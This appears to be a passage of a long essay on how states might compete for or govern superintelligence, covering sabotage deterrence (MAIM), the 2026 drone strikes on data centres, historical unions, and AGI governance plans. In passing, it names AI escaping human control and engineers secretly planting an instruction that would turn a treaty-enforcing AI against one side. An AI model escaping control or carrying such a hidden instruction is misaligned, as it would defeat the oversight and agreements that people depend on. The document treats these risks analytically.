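Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced AI depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars and produce too much heat to be easily put underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. An attacker might therefore need to damage only a few essential parts of a project. Protecting all of them would take time and money that the leader wanted to spend on extending its lead.

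Threats of sabotage are a good way to keep the peace for now, but they depend on the leading state staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But any leading state has a strong reason to protect its systems from theft, and some of those precautions would also make sabotage harder.

Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work and a rival carries out one successful attack at the end of each year.

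| Work destroyed by each attack | Time to finish the project |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 36 months |
| 9 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | Never |

Sabotage stops a project only if each attack destroys all the progress made since the last one. Smaller delays could still help the attacker catch up, but it might then take the lead and face sabotage itself. MAIM could therefore keep the two sides level without ending their race.

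Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might use it to prevent the attack. If Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months or years is right, rivals would have time to act before the leader reached superintelligence, but the leader would also have a reason to hurry through the last stage.

The veto would probably come in stages. Superintelligence might quickly make computers harder to hack, but the leader would still need to build defences against missiles. The trailing state would then lose its mildest options first. By the time it was most afraid, it might have to choose between bombing the leader's data centres and doing nothing.

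### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Ukrainian hackers had already destroyed data at a Russian centre with military links in 2024, according to Asia Times (2026).

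The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers interrupted banking, payments and delivery services. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that a failure in one should not bring down the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three. Amazon advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict.

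There is no good evidence that Iran was trying to slow the development of AI. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify how data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work, though Asia Times is less sure that Iran hit the Bahrain site on purpose. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, partly to run Claude for intelligence work, but according to Fortune (2026) it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any military computing. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether the sites were doing such work. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life, and warn companies that support the American military.

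The strikes show that cheap drones can disable large data centres, and that a government already at war may treat commercial ones as targets. They are weaker evidence about MAIM, because they do not show that a government would start a conflict to stop a rival's AI project. Iran was also attacking buildings close to its own territory, whereas a strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be harder to carry out and much more likely to bring massive retaliation.

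Spreading computers among nearby sites did not keep the UAE region running normally, but customers could still move their work to data centres in other countries. A large AI training project might not be able to move, since it would need another site with enough spare chips. The strikes also suggest that attacks high on the MAIM ladder could hurt many civilians even if nobody died in the buildings. The same data centre may serve an army, a bank and a hospital, and an attacker often cannot tell who is using it.

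### The danger of a standing threat

Nuclear deterrence depended on the ability to survive an attack and retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on the ability to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this description. They say states would use sabotage to stop an imminent threat rather than to punish an earlier attack, so it could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible. They add that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though real conditions have often fit its theoretical assumptions poorly.

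Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their reply how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but they do not remove Mazarr's worry. A country with well-hidden missile submarines loses little by waiting another day, because it could still retaliate tomorrow. But if a country relies on sabotage, its rival may have moved the project or learned to defend it by then, so the country has a reason to act on weak evidence. This is again the preventive motive, even though Hendrycks and Khoja call the attacks preemptive.

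Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, feared that threats of sabotage would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other so anxiously that a mistake became likely. Suppose a government had a 2 percent chance each month of attacking because of a false alarm. Over five years, it would have about a 70 percent chance of making that mistake at least once. With two such governments, the chance that at least one would do so is about 91 percent.

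Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that a mistake need not be a disaster if sabotage begins on a small scale. Wrongly disrupting one experiment does less harm than wrongly bombing a city. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Sabotage could give such a country a less dangerous way to act on its fears.

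Hendrycks and Khoja want small, early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The rival can take the warning only if it recognizes the damage as sabotage and has a good idea who caused it, but knowing this also puts its leaders under pressure to retaliate. Sabotage that looks like a technical fault avoids retaliation but gives no warning.

Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government that stops its AI programme loses roughly as much as it would if a rival wrecked the programme, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and holding back at 0, and loses 5 by trying. If sabotage only destroys the programme, the government will try unless it expects sabotage to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. If successful sabotage also did another 100 in damage, a chance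 of about 48 percent would be enough to deter it. Threats to do more than destroy the programme are therefore more effective, but they also bring both sides closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government that ignored the threat. That government would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky research methods. If it refused to negotiate and hardened its project despite repeated warnings, other states would have clearer evidence that it was hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would persist in the face of such a response.

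Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would probably delay a bid for a singleton rather than stop it, unless rivals could keep doing great damage to the project without starting a war. It would also give a determined government more reason to hide its work. The size of present data centres limits how much a government could hide, but secrecy would become easier if researchers found ways to build powerful AI with less hardware. Rivals would then have more reason to suspect each other and would find it harder to tell when their suspicions were wrong.

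### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

MAIM's supporters want to deter the bid for supremacy, but a government may care more about deterring attacks on its own AI projects. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that a government can do this by protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals and rewarding them for leaving the projects alone. He adds that China might not want to attack, because its leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to copy the technology and use it better.

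Protection includes air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare facilities. It doesn't depend on an enemy believing a threat, but the owner has to pay for it in advance, and an enemy can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that they could be worth trying even with a tiny chance of success. Protection can also include destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which could itself start a war.

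Protection against sabotage would make an AI project safer whether it was peaceful or a bid to dominate the world. If the leader in AI protected itself well, its rivals would lose their chance to stop it, and concealment would make it harder for them to tell which of the two they faced.

Threatening retaliation is easier for a country that already has powerful armed forces. The threat should be credible against a large missile attack on American or Chinese data centres, since the attacker would struggle to hide its responsibility and would risk a major war. It is much less credible against a small or deniable attack. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI programme might not deter an attack, because a state losing the AI race might willingly give up its weaker programme to destroy the leading state's.

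Mueller mentions that a government can make retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise the opposite, keeping data centres away from cities. A strike on a remote site would kill far fewer people than a strike on a site in a city, but it would also be easier to order. Threats of retaliation would probably limit rivals to covert sabotage, which might slow a bid for supremacy without ending it.

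Reassurance is the only one of the three that deals directly with the fear of subordination. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders could not accept what they expected from peace, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same. The United States could share technology, open its projects to inspection, or even leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable so that others could punish it for abusing its power. But reputations change slowly, and a government can withdraw benefits or break its promises. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

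Deliberate vulnerability would be the most effective of these measures against a singleton, because rivals would keep the power to interrupt any bid to become one. It would also be hard to arrange, because many private companies own American AI infrastructure, and its size and spare capacity make it difficult to leave the whole system exposed. A leader could promise to remain vulnerable and then quietly strengthen its defences, so the arrangement would last only while others could check that it was still vulnerable.

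Governments can combine these approaches only up to a point. They cannot fully protect a project and also leave it open to attack to reassure rivals. Sharing technology may help a rival build better weapons. Mueller favours measures that involve few of these trade-offs, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify an attacker. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces.

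### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. It would make its society harder to harm through measures such as dispersing AI facilities, protecting power and water supplies, improving cybersecurity and training people to cope with disruption.

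He expects most of the danger to come from many separate threats, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen with AI or an AI system escaping control. Attacking another country's data centres would do little to prevent these. If he is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, his strategy is safer than MAIM, because governments will have time to adapt and no single advance will justify a war.

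A trailing state that expected permanent subordination would have strong reason to break a promise not to attack, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone. He also advises the United States to avoid falling behind, but does not explain how China could be sure of doing the same. If American AI pulled far ahead, China would have more reason to break its promise.

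Mazarr's strategy would therefore do little to stop a bid for a singleton at the start. It might make the bid fail later, if other countries stayed close enough in AI and strong enough to retaliate. It would also give the leading country less reason to hide its work than MAIM would, since rivals would have promised not to interfere with that work.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies even more on limiting the harm that a rival's AI could do. They want the United States to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly and to protect its own AI industry. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible.

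If the countermeasures worked, reaching superintelligence first would not be enough to rule the world, and no country would need to attack a rival's laboratory to stay independent. But the countermeasures would have to keep up with weapons that the leader's AI might be inventing quickly. Other countries could also see them as part of a plan for domination. If the United States learned to neutralize China's newest weapons while protecting its own, China might feel less safe even if the only American aim was defense. Countermeasures that protected only the United States would also leave other countries exposed to an American bid to rule the world.

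Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could eventually bring rivals to an agreement. They doubt that suspicious governments would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Inspections backed by sabotage might let them do both. The trailing state would have the most bargaining power early, while it could still do serious damage. But at that stage the danger may seem too distant for either government to open its laboratories to the other.

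## Whether states would unite by consent

If every state freely joined a single world authority, none would have a reason to strike first. But governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons. States of roughly equal strength may unite because each expects to gain. A stronger state may offer the others money or a share of power in return for agreeing. It may also threaten them, for example with invasion, so that refusing would leave them worse off than they are now, and then claim that they consented.

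The best test of whether a state consents freely is what would happen if it refused. If it could carry on as before, its consent is free, even if the leader has paid for it. A growing lead in AI would make this test harder to apply, because the leader could make life outside the union worse just by getting stronger. A government that joined for fear of being helpless later would have had little choice, even though no one had threatened it.

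### The American, German and European unions

In 1787 the 13 American states belonged to a loose confederation that could not levy taxes. Delegates in Philadelphia drafted a constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it, and only among the states that did. Virginia had more than ten times as many people as Delaware, but no state could conquer the others. The small states insisted on equal votes in the Senate, and under the Constitution no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. This was mostly an agreement between rough equals, although enslaved people, nearly a fifth of the population, had no say in it.

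Rhode Island agreed less freely. It refused to send delegates to Philadelphia and ratified only in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the US Senate voted to cut off trade with it. The Constitution also didn't specify whether a state could secede. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and the war that brought them back killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

Force played a much larger part in German unification. Prussia defeated Austria and its German allies in 1866 and annexed Hanover and several other states. Most of the remaining northern states had little choice but to join a confederation under Prussian leadership. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, bargained with the southern states, which fought beside Prussia against France in 1870. Bavaria kept its own railways, postal service and peacetime command of its army, and Bismarck secretly paid its indebted king, Ludwig II.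 Bavaria's lower house approved the terms in January 1871 by 102 votes to 48, only two more than required.

Prussia had about three fifths of the new German Empire's people but took only 17 of the 58 votes in its federal council. It gave up little, because 14 votes could block any constitutional change. Bavaria won real concessions, but it had fought on the losing side in 1866 and had seen Prussia annex Hanover.

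The European Union is the most voluntary of the three unions and the furthest from being a single state. In 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Six countries set up the authority, and others later joined its successors by choice, often helped by subsidies from richer members. But the French parliament rejected a common European army in 1954, and members still control their own forces. When Britain left in 2020, no one used force to stop it.

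### What makes states give up their independence

The political scientist William Riker explained federations as bargains in *Federalism* (1964). The politicians who offer the bargain want to control more territory but are unable or unwilling to conquer it. Those who accept give up some independence because they want protection from a military or diplomatic threat, or a share in the gains from a stronger state's expansion. Riker claimed to find both sides' motives at the start of every lasting federation since the American one.

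The cases above fit this explanation fairly well. Britain still held forts on American soil in 1787, and the south German states feared France. But nearly every government faces some threat, so a scholar could find one behind almost any union. Daniel Ziblatt, in *Structuring the State* (2006), adds that a strong state can negotiate a federation only with partners able to govern themselves. Prussia could leave Bavaria to handle much of its own government, whereas Piedmont, which united Italy, found weak administrations in the south and ruled the region directly.

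In *Uniting States* (2011), Joseph Parent sets a stricter condition. He regards voluntary unions as rare, the "balancing coalitions of last resort" that states form when an ordinary alliance would not save them. Schwartz, in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, describes Parent's condition as an outside threat that is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". States facing a temporary threat need only an alliance. If a threat is greater for one state than another, the safer state has less reason to give up its independence.

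Schwartz objects that Parent left out the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958, and points to domestic politics as a cause of voluntary union. Syrian officers and politicians sought the union partly because they feared rivals at home, and another group of Syrian officers ended it three years later. A government might therefore join a world authority to protect itself from domestic rivals, and its successor might want to leave.

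Parent's own five cases are not very reassuring about what happens after states unite. Gran Colombia, a union in northern South America, had broken up by 1831, and Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905. The United States fought a civil war, and Switzerland fought a short one in 1847, just before it adopted a federal constitution. The fifth case is Europe, where integration may have reached a "glass ceiling", according to the publisher's description of Parent's book.

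### Uniting without an outside enemy

A world union would have no foreign state to defend itself against. President Ronald Reagan told the UN in 1987 that people would quickly forget their differences if aliens threatened the Earth. The nearest substitutes for an outside threat are dangers people create themselves, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI that escapes human control.

Fear of this kind has had some effect, but governments facing a shared danger usually look for the smallest agreement that will reduce it. *The Politics of World Federation* finds that the United States came closest to supporting world federation when officials were planning the UN in 1942 and 1943, and again during the Baruch Plan negotiations in 1946, but no federation resulted either time. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 badly frightened both superpowers, and the next year they agreed on a hotline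 and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Uncontrolled AI also fits Parent's condition poorly. Experts disagree about how intense the danger is, and a breakthrough in safety might end it. States also do not share the danger equally, because the leading state sees AI as an opportunity too, and the states behind it may fear the leader more than the technology. If the states behind did unite, they might unite against the leader, which would create two blocs.

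Culture is another difficulty. The Streit Council, which promotes federation among democracies, cites the political scientist Daniel Elazar's view that only some peoples have the political culture to sustain a federation. But political cultures change. The French and Germans who founded the coal and steel authority were at war six years before Schuman proposed it.

### Wendt's case that a world state is inevitable

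In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will eventually form whether or not anyone plans it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He guesses that it will emerge within 100 years, but says his argument doesn't depend on the date.

He sees two forces at work. The first is that individuals and states want others to recognize them as equals and will fight for recognition if denied it. The second is that states with no authority above them compete in weapons, which makes wars more destructive and refusing recognition more dangerous. Technology also makes it possible to govern larger areas.

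These forces push the world through five stages. In the first, states accept no limits on what they may do to each other. In the second, they form a society that respects sovereignty but still allows war. In the third, a world society, members settle disputes peacefully. In the fourth, a system of collective security, they all defend any member under attack. The fourth stage is still unstable because members can go back on their commitments, and only the fifth, a world state, makes recognition secure. This last step resembles the commitment problem, except that states demand equal standing instead of a share of the prize.

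Wendt calls his argument teleological, meaning that the end of a process helps to explain its course. He compares the process to a kitten growing into a cat, which happens without the kitten trying, unless disease or death intervenes. People can delay the formation of a world state or change the route to it, but Wendt thinks they cannot prevent it for ever. However, a nuclear war could end the process, much as death ends a kitten's growth.

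Wendt first became known for arguing that international anarchy is "what states make of it". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that if people's ideas and choices shape world politics, a world state is possible but not inevitable, and history can also move backwards. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* also objects, arguing that early choices close off later ones, so history need not converge on one end. The number of states has also been rising, with UN membership growing from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. According to *New Thinking on an Old Dream*, dozens of scholars have cited Wendt's article but none has explicitly endorsed it.

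Wendt makes a stronger case that there is pressure towards larger political units than that this pressure must end in a world state. Even if he is right about both, his theory does not imply that the route would be peaceful, since he regards conflict as the mechanism that moves the world from one stage to the next.

### Kant's reason to refuse

Immanuel Kant also thought that conflict pushed states towards cooperation, but he wanted them to stop short of a world state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government spreads over more territory, so a universal monarchy would become a despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. Two years later, in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he proposed a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, unlike the American union, which he thought could not be dissolved.

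Wendt notes that Kant rejected a world state partly because of the technology of his day. A world government with AI surveillance and automated police might enforce its laws anywhere on Earth, which would remove Kant's worry that distance weakens the law. But it would also worsen his worry about despotism, because he expected a universal despotism to collapse, and one with AI might not. A state that feared a lasting despotism might refuse to join even on very generous terms.

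### The hold-out problem

A world union would be incomplete if any of the nine nuclear states refused to join. If each was 95 percent likely to join, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all nine would join would be 63 percent. If each was 90 percent likely, it would be 39 percent. In practice, their decisions would influence one another, and a state might well join because the others had.

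Some states would hold out for better terms. If the union needed all nine nuclear states, each could demand a large share of the gains in return for joining, and if each demanded more than a ninth, the demands would exceed the total gains. The Americans avoided this in 1787 by letting nine of the thirteen states begin without the others. That stopped any single state from blocking the union, but it left Rhode Island facing a much stronger neighbour.

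Other states might refuse to join whatever they were offered. The union would then have toLeave them out or coerce them. The threat of losing trade helped bring Rhode Island into the United States, but Rhode Island was small and surrounded by member states. Sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and invading a nuclear state would risk a nuclear war.

An incomplete union would be good enough for many purposes. If every country but one small nuclear state belonged to it, most of the world's arms races would be over. A hold-out that could build superintelligence alone would be more dangerous, because a breakthrough there could undo everything the others had agreed on. China would therefore be a far more serious hold-out than North Korea.

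A state that stayed out would fear a growing union as it would any other rising power, because the union could promise to leave outsiders alone and break that promise once it was stronger. Even a peaceful union of most of the world could therefore give the last powerful state outside it a reason to attack.

### Guarantees for those who join

The hold-out problem would be smaller if joining were less dangerous. In the bargaining model, a guaranteed share of about 22 percent of the prize was enough to prevent a war, provided it was enforced. Founders of a union could write fixed shares of votes or income into its constitution. They could also give members a veto, put the most dangerous technology under joint control, merge in stages, or let members leave.

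Guarantees to member states, such as a right to leave, help only while members keep some independent means of enforcing them. Britain could leave the European Union because it still had its own army, currency and civil service. A country that had handed over its army and its most advanced AI decades earlier might still have a legal right to leave, but it could not survive outside.

A merger in stages lets each side test the other before it gives up much. It works best if members can still go back after each stage. Carthage's concessions to Rome also came in stages, but the Romans gave up nothing in return. Members could reduce the danger of one-sided concessions by transferring matching powers at the same time, but they would have to agree on what counted as a match, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1946.

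Strong vetoes and rights of exit also conflict with the definition of a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires a top-level agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could not do that if a member could leave with its nuclear weapons or veto any action against itself. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council, for example, can block enforcement against itself. A member can also use a veto to protect an ally. Serious EU sanctions against Poland required the agreement of every other member, and in 2017 Hungary promised to block them.

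Some vetoes do less damage. American states are guaranteed equal votes in the Senate, which limits what the union can do to a state without giving that state a way to threaten the union. A singleton could likewise give each region a veto over changes to its language or local laws. But a state afraid of permanent subordination would probably want more. Keeping the ability to resist would be most likely to reassure it, but there would be no singleton while the state had that ability.

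Consent is therefore more likely to produce a strong league than a singleton, at least at first. The league might become a singleton later if its members came to trust each other and let their vetoes lapse. It might also become one by fighting members that tried to leave, as the United States did.

### Whether AI could make promises binding

AI might let states keep a guarantee in force after losing the power to defend it. Two rivals could jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty, give it control of the relevant weapons or data centres, and design it so that neither could change its instructions alone. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could let an institution pursue fixed goals for an extremely long time. The institution could store exact copies of its founding instructions and use AI to check that nobody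 had departed from them.

Both sides would have to be sure that the AI system enforcing the treaty would do what they intended. Researchers cannot yet establish this for advanced AI, and one side's engineers could secretly plant an instruction that turned the system against the other side. Both sides would also have to hand over control before either had consolidated its power, while each still hoped to win. Once they had done so, any mistakes in the treaty might last as long as its good provisions.

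An AI that could enforce a treaty against the strongest state would be the highest authority, so states that built one would be creating a singleton by agreement. If the design worked, its powers would be limited to those in the treaty.

Less ambitiously, an AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre, report only whether it had found a violation, and then delete the information it had gathered. Governments might then accept inspections that would otherwise expose their military and commercial secrets. But inspections would only detect broken promises, and other states would still have to be strong enough to respond.

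### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

Some researchers propose that countries agree to share control of AGI before anyone builds it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose an international project mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and also because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory.

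Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had about 60 percent of Intelsat's votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so the Americans had to win over some European governments. After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5 percent, which was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

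The interim agreements also committed the United States to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. It is encouraging that the leading country kept its promise to renegotiate even though it expected to lose influence. But Intelsat's main technology was commercial, and armed forces ran their own satellites. The Soviet Union could safely stay out and start a small rival network, because relaying telephone calls would not let anyone dominate the world.

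Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If AI progress then accelerated enough, the board might control a system that could disarm every army. Countries that thought they were joining a research project would in effect have agreed to a world government.

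This possibility makes voting rules unusually important. *AGI and World Government* recommends fixed voting shares, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. It also rejects equal votes for every country, which would give each of about 100 smaller countries at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, so the paper favours a temporary arrangement that members would later renegotiate.

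MacAskill's detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Shares in the project would bring profits and votes.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
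| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, by purchase | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders. Together, the nine founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass any major decision even if every other country opposed it. China could buy all 23 percent of the shares on sale and still be unable to block a decision the founders agreed on.

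The founders would also have physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could disable the project's data centres. The project would encrypt its AI models and split them into parts, which nobody could combine unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The switches would work rather like MAIM, except that the leader would have agreed to them. They would be useful only until someone secretly copied a model or built a data centre without a switch.

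Countries outside the project would need its permission to train the most advanced models. In return, they would get a share of the profits, access to its AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. American allies would largely be agreeing in exchange for the benefits. China would be closer to agreeing under threat, because it would have to halt its leading AI projects or lose that trade. It would also have no switch to enforce the promise about sovereignty.

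The members would replace the interim treaty within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might no longer need its partners the way it needed foreign ground stations in the 1960s. MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress. He has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing it, partly because he now thinks a very large acceleration in AI research is less likely.

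The plan is most plausible as a way to keep one member of a democratic alliance from dominating the others. It would do less to prevent war with a rival outside the alliance, and might increase the danger, because the rival would face the combined resources of nine countries. *AGI and World Government* acknowledges that outsiders who expect a world government might steal AI models, take risks with safety or attack data centres. It proposes offering outsiders large benefits and credible reassurances, but favours giving authoritarian governments little formal power.

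### Letting rivals buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggests using ordinary company ownership instead of a new international organization. In one version, an American company would lead the development of AGI and sell shares around the world. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Rivals would then gain from the company's success, even if they still feared it.

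The main danger to foreign owners would be the American government, which could seize the company or tax away its profits. Bostrom proposes laws, treaties and public pledges against this, and would put some of the data centres in other countries. If the United States broke its word, those countries could seize the data centres as a last resort. He also hopes that powerful Americans who own shares would defend everyone's property rights.

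A foreign government could own many shares in the company and still have little control over it. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others 1,000. If one share in 100 carried 1,000 votes, a foreign government that owned 20 percent of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute votes widely too, but the host government might not allow a rival a real say in a technology with military uses. The United States already blocks foreign investments that it thinks threaten its security.

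Bostrom accepts that this much participation would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects. They might fear that the United States would keep the best AI for itself even if it respected their shares. He thinks investment could make their efforts less urgent, and that they might rely on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. One advantage of the idea is that it resembles present arrangements, since investors in many countries already own shares in AI companies. But a share in the profits is worth little to a government that fears for its independence, unless it is also confident that it will survive.

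### The American and Chinese talks on superintelligence

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of this. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the term Trump prefers for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording".

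Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Xi's published remarks called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

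This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could reduce the danger of accidental war if both armed forces kept to it. But Bessent described no inspections, and neither side can easily tell how much of the other's targeting software works without people.

The warning channel is also unfinished. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report on the Shenzhen meeting, said that the two governments still had to settle its details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to decide which were serious enough to pass on. The next round of the dialogue was due by November, but it is unclear whether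 officials held it separately from the summit.

Neither the United States nor China has given the other any authority over its AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The summit took place days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

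Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve given their current relations. He thinks the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As long as both governments think they can win, the United States has little reason to offer China a real share of control, and China has little reason to accept a minority share.

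## Whether the danger of the transition is worth accepting

A government that could not unite the world by consent might still argue that forming a singleton was worth a war. A divided world runs some risk of catastrophe every year, and the risk accumulates as long as the division lasts. The transition is dangerous only once, so if it ended the yearly risk, a long enough future would justify almost any danger it involved.

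With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.5% | 22.2% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 86.6% |

Suppose that an attempt to form a singleton has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the world is safe afterwards. Staying divided for a century is equally dangerous if division carries a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.22 percent. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, division becomes more dangerous than the attempt after about 45 years, and if it is 0.1 percent, after about 223 years. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured either risk.

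### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known reason to think that a divided world may become much more dangerous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom regards this as luck, and asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

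The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

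Some black-ball technologies would put mass destruction within reach of ordinary people, and states could prevent it only by watching everyone closely. Others would tempt governments to cause the destruction themselves. For example, if technology let whichever state struck first in a nuclear war escape almost unharmed, mutual fear could easily start one. Better policing at home would not remove that fear, but an authority above the states could order them all to disarm and check that they had. Bostrom adds that, for his hypothesis, a single superpower could fill this role if it was dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

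This is a reason to want a singleton, but Bostrom does not recommend fighting a war to create one. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he deliberately sets aside most of the drawbacks of world governance. He also notes that a state able to impose its will on everyone else already provides a weak kind of global governance. His argument therefore covers the benefits of dominance but not the harm done in achieving it. A war that killed 15 percent of humanity would be one of the disasters that the singleton was supposed to prevent.

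### How well anyone knows the yearly risk

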